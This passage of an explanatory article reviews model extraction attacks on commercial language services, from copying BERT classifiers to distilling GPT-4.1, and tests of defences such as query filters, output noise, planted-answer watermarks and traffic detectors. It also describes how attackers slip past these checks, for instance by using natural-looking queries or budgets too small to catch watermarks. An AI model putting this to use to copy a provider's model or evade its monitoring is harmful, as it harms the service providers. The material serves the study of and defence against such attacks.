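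A classifier such as a sentiment service returns one label or a few probabilities per query, while a generative language model can return paragraphs, and every word can be used to train the copy. The copy of a language model is also usually much smaller than the original. In *Let Them Steal*, a simulated attacker asked GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, between 100 and 2,000 questions and trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on the answers. The questions covered medicine, finance and law, and the attacker based new ones on concepts mentioned in earlier answers. This kind of attacker wants knowledge of a subject, so random words would be no use as queries.

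The most important difference from the BERT case is that GPT-4.1 has no known public base model. Its weights are private, and it has no separate head for each task. The attacker therefore can't start close to the victim, so the part of the BERT result that depends on identical starting weights doesn't apply. As with BERT, a strong public model still lets an attacker learn from another model's answers with fewer examples.

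Zhao and colleagues argue that copying becomes easier as commercial models standardise on the Transformer design. The BERT studies only partly support this. QANet's poor results on nonsense queries suggest that the attacker gained most from pretraining, which a shared design would not provide without the trained weights.

The 2019 result still applies directly to a company that fine-tunes an open-weight language model for classification and sells access to it. An attacker might guess which open model the company used and start from the same weights.

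### Other sources of labels

An attacker needs a service's answers only if they are cheaper or better than labels from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues estimated the price of human labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They give the rate as 0.05 cents per sentence, but their total of $480.65 for 9,613 sentences comes to 5 cents each, or about $30 an hour at the speed they observed.

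At 5 cents a label, it is possible to put prices on the earlier comparison between queries and real examples.

| Task | Labelling a tenth of the real data | Queries for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | $337 | about $8 with Wikipedia text, $130 with random words |
| MNLI | $1,960 | not reached with $2,460 of Wikipedia text |

For sentiment, the queries were far cheaper than human labels. For MNLI, human labels gave a better model for less money, though their $1,960 price leaves out the cost of writing the sentence pairs. The 5-cent rate doesn't fit SQuAD because someone has to write each question and mark its answer. Matching a tenth of SQuAD's real data would take about $115 of Wikipedia queries or $595 of random-word queries, which is 1.3 or 6.8 cents per real question. At $30 an hour, those per-question amounts pay for about two and eight seconds of work, too little to write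 a question and mark its answer, so copying would be cheaper for SQuAD if the extrapolated prices are right.

Instead of copying a specialised classifier, a developer can also give a general language model an instruction such as "label this post as hateful or not" and train a small model on the answers. Dai and colleagues did this in effect when they used ChatGPT as a victim, and their best copy came within four points of its accuracy. This result covers one task and one early model, and newer models are probably better labellers.

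General models make the old attack less valuable for tasks that a short instruction can describe. An attacker who wants a film-review classifier can get labels from a general model, and no longer needs a film-review service or a base model that matches it. The choice between the general model and the service depends on accuracy and price. Google's sentiment service costs a tenth of a cent per short text after the free units, so a general model is cheaper if it labels a text for less than that.

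A specialised service keeps its value when its labels follow rules that outsiders don't know, such as an insurer's private categories for claims. A general model can't apply those rules unless someone supplies them, so these private classifiers are the most worth copying.

### What outsiders can and cannot measure

Outsiders can measure how accurate a live service is on a public test set, how often a copy agrees with it, and whether inputs that fool the copy also fool the service. They can sometimes check their assumptions indirectly. For example, Wallace and colleagues found that the translation services scored about equally on the public dataset's training and test portions, which suggests that the companies had not trained on that data.

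People who try to copy a commercial service usually can't tell which base model it uses, except perhaps when its encoder is frozen. If a copy scores three points below the service, the cause could be a mismatched base model, unsuitable queries or too few of them. No one outside the company can change the service's base model and repeat the test.

Outsiders also can't train a second Google Translate, so they have no baseline like the five independently trained SQuAD victim models. This makes the copy's similarity score of 65.6 hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues state that their altered sentences worked as of April 2020, but a company can update its model at any time without telling its customers.

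Providers know their own base model and can see the queries, but they can't see what customers do with the answers. Heavy traffic may come from an attacker or from a company analysing its own reviews. The provider also can't see the attacker's base model or the finished copy unless the attacker releases the copy or offers it as a service.

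## Tests of defences

A provider can try to recognise a copyist's queries, make its answers less useful for training a copy, or mark its answers so that a copy can be identified later. Krishna and colleagues looked for defences that keep the service useful to customers, go unnoticed by attackers and don't require retraining the victim model. Attackers who know about a defence can usually weaken it, so tests against unsuspecting attackers show close to the best protection a provider can expect.

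### Filtering out nonsense

A person could easily spot some random queries, such as an MNLI premise that begins "wicket eagle connecting beauty". Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers to detect such inputs automatically, one for MNLI and one for SQuAD. They labelled the task's own examples "real" and their Wikipedia queries "fake", and gave each classifier the victim's logits and final-layer vectors for every input. A service using such a classifier would return a random answer to any input it flagged, so a copy would learn nothing from that answer.

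The table shows how often the filters correctly told real inputs from fake ones.

| Fake inputs | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia queries | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Random-word queries | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Real inputs with their words shuffled | 87.4% | 99.7% |

The filters, trained only on Wikipedia queries, detected random-word queries equally well. They relied mainly on the vectors. A filter that used only the logits reached 90.7% on MNLI's Wikipedia queries and 81.5% on SQuAD's, probably because the victim model often makes near-certain predictions on meaningless inputs.

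When the filter wrongly flags an honest customer's query, the customer gets a random answer. Krishna and colleagues report only overall accuracy, on test sets with equal numbers of real and fake inputs. If the MNLI filter makes mistakes equally often on both, it flags 0.7% of honest queries. In a service where 1% of a million queries come from an attacker, it would flag 9,930 of the attacker's queries and 6,930 honest ones, so about two in five flagged queries would be honest. The true share could be higher, because the filter's real training examples came from MNLI and it may wrongly flag customers who send unusual kinds of text.

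The study measured how well the filters recognise fake queries. It did not try to copy a filtered service, so it doesn't show how much the filters would reduce a copy's accuracy.

Such filters miss natural queries because they look like customers' queries. The Wikipedia queries for MNLI and SQuAD are recognisable because the attacker puts random words into the hypothesis and jumbles the question. A sentiment service takes a single text, so any grammatical sentence could come from a customer. He and colleagues copied their classifiers with Amazon reviews and news articles, and ordinary film reviews are enough to calculate the head on a frozen encoder. A filter strict enough to reject these would also reject customers' queries. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend filtering only for tasks where an attacker can't easily collect real inputs, such as inference and question answering.

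### A service that can decline to answer

A model can also learn to decline nonsense queries itself. In SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the question-answering dataset, the paragraph doesn't answer 33.4% of the questions, so a model trained on it can return "no answer". Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on this dataset and repeated their attack. The victim declined 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries. The table gives F1 on the development questions.

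| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Random-word copy | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Wikipedia copy | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

The copy trained on random-word queries learned to decline questions and little else. Each overall score is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, so about half the development questions must be unanswerable. A program that always declined would therefore score about 50, slightly more than this copy did. The Wikipedia copy did better because the victim answered about 21.4% of Wikipedia queries, compared with 2.8% of random-word queries.

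Declining queries also makes the attack more expensive. An attacker needs about 36 random-word queries, or about five Wikipedia queries, to get one answer. At the 2019 price estimate for SQuAD, 87,599 answered queries would cost about $4,100 with random words and $540 with Wikipedia text, compared with $115 when the service answers every query. A competitor might still be willing to pay that much.

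This defence partly helps honest users, since declining a question that has no answer in the passage is better than marking an irrelevant phrase. However, the service sometimes declines questions it could have answered. The victim scored 82.1 on answerable questions, while the SQuAD 1.1 victim scored 90.6 on a dataset in which every question has an answer. Wrongly declined questions may account for only part of that gap, because the datasets and training also differ. Krishna and colleagues tested the defence only on question answering and note that attackers can easily detect it. A sentiment or inference service would need an extra "none of these" class and examples to train it on.

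### Hiding or blurring the probabilities

He et al. tested two defences meant to make a classifier's answers less informative. They applied each to their four classifiers, then copied the defended classifiers using reviews or news articles as queries, with a 1x query budget.

One defence adjusts the temperature, a number τ by which the service divides the logits before applying softmax. With τ = 5, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.60 and 0.40; with τ = 0.5, they become 0.98 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, the output becomes a hard label. The top answer never changes, so customers who use only the label are unaffected, but those who use the probabilities to decide which cases to check by hand get misleading values.

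The other defence adds random noise to every probability, and strong noise can change the top answer. Each cell in the table gives the victim's accuracy followed by the copy's, in per cent.

| Defence | Yelp | Trustpilot | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 / 94.1 | 85.5 / 85.3 | 94.5 / 90.5 | 97.1 / 88.2 |
| Hard labels | 95.6 / 93.7 | 85.5 / 84.6 | 94.5 / 90.0 | 97.1 / 85.6 |
| Temperature 5 | 95.6 / 94.5 | 85.5 / 85.3 | 94.5 / 90.9 | 97.1 / 86.7 |
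| Moderate noise (0.2) | 95.5 / 93.7 | 85.4 / 85.1 | 94.3 / 90.2 | 95.4 / 85.3 |
| Strong noise (0.5) | 87.8 / 92.5 | 63.2 / 82.7 | 76.4 / 89.0 | 62.2 / 81.8 |

Hard labels lowered the copies' scores by 0.4 to 2.6 points, and a temperature of 5 slightly improved two of the copies. Changing the temperature rescales the differences between logits without removing them, so its small effect is unsurprising.

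Strong noise reduced the services' accuracy far more than the copies'. The AG News service fell from 94.5% to 76.4%, while its copy fell only from 90.5% to 89.0%. All four copies were more accurate than the noisy services they copied.

He et al. call this result surprising and only conjecture that the noisy probabilities still contain useful information. A likely reason is that training on many answers averages out the noise. Suppose the noisy service receives 100 articles about sport, labels 76 of them "sport" and spreads the other 24 evenly over the three remaining topics. A customer who submits one article has a 24% chance of a wrong answer. The copy trains on all 100 articles, with 76 labelled "sport" and only 8 labelled with each other topic. Nothing in the articles predicts which ones were mislabelled, so the copy can learn to label articles about sport as "sport".

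The training loss leads to the same conclusion. If the service adds noise *ε*ₖ to the probability of each answer *k*, the copy's loss on a query becomes

loss = −Σₖ (*g*(*x*)ₖ + *ε*ₖ) · log *g*′(*x*)ₖ

The noise is positive as often as negative and does not depend on the text, so over many queries its effect on the copy's loss averages out to zero.

If the noise averages out over many queries, copies trained on fewer queries should lose more, and they did. Strong noise lowered the blog copy's score by 6.4 points (7,098 queries) and the Trustpilot copy's by 2.6 (22,142 queries), but the AG News and Yelp copies, with 112,000 and 520,000 queries, lost only 1.5 and 1.6. The four tasks differ in other ways too, so this supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Averaging would also mean that the noise hurts honest customers more than attackers, because a customer who sends one query gets the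 full error, while an attacker averages it out over thousands. Errors that followed a consistent pattern would not cancel out, but they would harm customers too.

Changing the victim's outputs had more effect on attempts to fool it than on copying. On AG News, 47.5% of the altered texts made with the copy fooled the victim when it had no defence, and 33.0% did when it returned only the label (hard labels). Hard labels also lowered the rate by 8 to 14 points on the other three tasks, but a temperature of 5 raised it on all four. Returning only the label is therefore an easy defence with some value, even though it hardly changes the copy's accuracy.

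### Planting wrong answers to identify a copy

Watermarking is meant to detect copies, not prevent them. The provider picks a tiny share of queries at random, returns a wrong answer to each and keeps a record. Neural networks can memorise odd individual examples, so a copy trained on these answers will tend to repeat them. If the provider later suspects that a competitor's service is a copy, it can send the recorded queries there and count how many of the wrong answers come back.

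Krishna and colleagues planted wrong answers on 0.1% of the Wikipedia queries, about 393 for MNLI and 88 for SQuAD at 1x. For MNLI they rearranged the probabilities so that a different label had the highest one. For SQuAD they returned a single word that barely overlapped with the true answer. In the table, a training pass is one run through all the queries, and the SQuAD figures for planted answers count exact matches.

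| Task | Copy | Training passes | Score on real inputs | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Unmarked | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| | Marked | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| | Marked | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| SQuAD | Unmarked | 3 | 86.2 F1 | 0.0% |
| | Marked | 3 | 86.3 F1 | 5.7% |
| | Marked | 10 | 84.8 F1 | 74.7% |

The widest gap on MNLI, 87.2% against 2.8%, is between copies trained for different lengths of time, because the study did not include an unmarked copy trained for ten passes. The mark was much weaker after three passes, especially on SQuAD. The mark also worked when the MNLI service returned only labels, and the marked copy then repeated 94.6% of the planted answers after ten passes.

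The unmarked copy is also a poor stand-in for an innocent competitor. It was trained on the victim's true answers to these queries, so it gave those answers rather than the planted ones. A model that had never seen the queries would answer them in its own way, as the five independently trained SQuAD victims did. An innocent inference model that guessed at random would match about a third of the planted labels, or 131 of 393, with a standard deviation of about 9. A marked copy would match about 207 after three passes and 343 after ten, so the provider could still tell them apart. On SQuAD, an innocent model is unlikely to pick the same odd word even once, so a few matches would be suspicious.

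This defence gives customers one deliberately wrong answer in every thousand. Most would never notice, because the MNLI victim model already gets about 142 in every thousand wrong, but a provider of medical or legal classifiers might find even one hard to justify.

The copyist loses almost no accuracy either, since the marked MNLI copy was only half a point less accurate than the unmarked one after the same training. The provider also needs access to the suspected copy, which it has if a competitor sells the copy as a service, but not if someone keeps it private to search for inputs that fool the victim. Small attacks may escape detection altogether, because at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends 200 queries will most likely receive no planted answers.

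### Watching the traffic

A newer approach examines many queries together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026) tests this approach on data that includes the 2019 random-word and Wikipedia queries for all four BERT tasks.

The detector turns each query into a vector with a public sentence encoder. It then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with samples of the service's past honest traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, its square is

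MMD² = similarity within the window + similarity within past traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

where each similarity is an average over pairs of queries. If both sets come from the same mix of customers, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. If the window contains many queries of an unfamiliar kind, the last average drops and the result rises. To set the alarm threshold, the provider compares batches of past traffic with one another and takes a value that 95% of those comparisons stay below. It needs no examples of attacks.

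The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm when the attacker's queries made up 5% or 10% of a window (75 or 150 queries), averaged over three runs.

| Service | Attacker's queries | 5% of window | 10% of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Random words | 88.0% | 100% |
| | Wikipedia | 52.7% | 100% |
| MNLI | Random words | 65.3% | 100% |
| | Wikipedia | 11.3% | 100% |
| SQuAD | Random words | 86.0% | 100% |
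| | Wikipedia | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| BoolQ | Random words | 90.7% | 100% |
| | Wikipedia | 4.0% | 51.3% |

At 25% and above, the detector caught every window in all eight cases. Random words were easier to detect than Wikipedia text on every task. The gap was widest on SQuAD and BoolQ, whose real inputs also come from Wikipedia.

The detector also caught windows containing selected Wikipedia sentences like those that Dai and colleagues used in their small attacks. When these sentences made up 10% of a window, it flagged at least 99% of such windows on all four classifiers tested. When they made up 5%, it flagged between 28% and 100%. This is an advantage over the nonsense filter, because the sentences are mostly natural text. When attackers adapted their queries to the detector on SST-2, the alarm rate at 5% fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the accuracy of their copies also fell, from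 76.4% to about 67%.

The detector changes no answers, so it does little direct harm to honest customers. Across all fourteen pairs of attack and normal traffic in the study, it raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows of 1,500 queries. A service with 1.5 million daily queries would see about three false alarms a day. Each alarm covers a whole window, possibly with queries from many customers, and doesn't identify which queries are suspicious. The harm to honest customers therefore depends on how the provider responds, since cutting off everyone in the window would block many of them to stop one attacker.

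The honest traffic in the BERT tests came from the task's own dataset, so the simulated customers of the sentiment service all sent film-review text. Real customers are more varied, which would probably make an attacker harder to detect. The detector also depends on a clean record of past traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of that record, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0% on average. When they made up 5%, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of honest windows. A provider whose model has already been copied could calibrate the detector on attack queries without knowing it.

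Older detectors worked poorly on text. In its original form, PRADA, a 2019 detector built to protect image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users' traffic and caught only 49.0% of attackers.

### Defences for models that write text

Recent research on defences mostly concerns large language models, and its results don't apply directly to a BERT classifier. The provider of a model that writes paragraphs can use thousands of small wording choices to hide a signal or disrupt a copy's training, but a classifier's short answer offers almost no such choices.

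*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested ten defences on text generators. It includes no classifiers and no random-word or Wikipedia queries. In the defence tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model, and attackers trained a related 7-billion-parameter model on the victim's answers to 1,000 queries.

Three of the ten defences rewrite answers or steer their wording to make them poor training material. One, antidistillation sampling, adjusts the model's word choice as it writes. It reduced the quality of copies from an attack that builds follow-up questions from earlier answers, but had little effect on two attacks that use a fixed list of questions. Another, which has a model rewrite each complete answer before release, weakened the copies more consistently but only modestly.

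Three more defences hide a statistical signal in the wording, for the same purpose as the planted answers of 2019. The signal often failed to appear in the trained copies, and for one method the score sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This doesn't contradict the BERT result, because the 2019 copies had to memorise particular wrong answers to particular queries, whereas these copies had to pick up a slight bias in word choice from 1,000 texts. A seventh defence, which compares a suspect model's answers to test questions with the victim's, did not reliably separate copies from unrelated models.

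The last three defences are detectors, including PRADA and the MMD detector from June. The MMD detector recognised the attack that generates its own follow-up questions but could hardly distinguish the fixed list of natural questions from honest traffic. The benchmark used batches of only 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in June, and smaller windows had already weakened the detector in the earlier tests. The two studies share their first and last authors, who therefore had an interest in the detector doing well. Like the SQuAD and BoolQ rows above, the result suggests that traffic analysis for BERT services works worst when the attacker's queries resemble the customers'.

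The defence in *Let Them Steal*, also from June 2026, is designed to waste the attacker's budget. It uses a prepared network of about 1,500 true but useless facts for each subject, such as obsolete medical theories. When a session looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of these facts to its answers. An attacker who bases new questions on earlier answers then asks about that fact and is led to others like it. In the simulated attacks on GPT-4.1, this lowered the copies' agreement with the victim by 6.2% on average.

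The paper reports no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, but it used benchmark test questions to represent them. Its rule for spotting suspicious sessions could still flag a legitimate user who asks many questions. The suspicion score rises with longer questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of queries in a session. With the paper's settings and an assumed budget of 1,000 queries, a user crosses the threshold by asking, in one session, roughly 140 long questions that contain such words. The defence would then add true but irrelevant remarks to the answers.

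According to the paper, the trap is less effective against attackers who don't read the answers and follow them up. Random-word queries never depend on earlier answers, and a classifier's answer has no room for an extra sentence, so this defence has no obvious equivalent for a BERT service.
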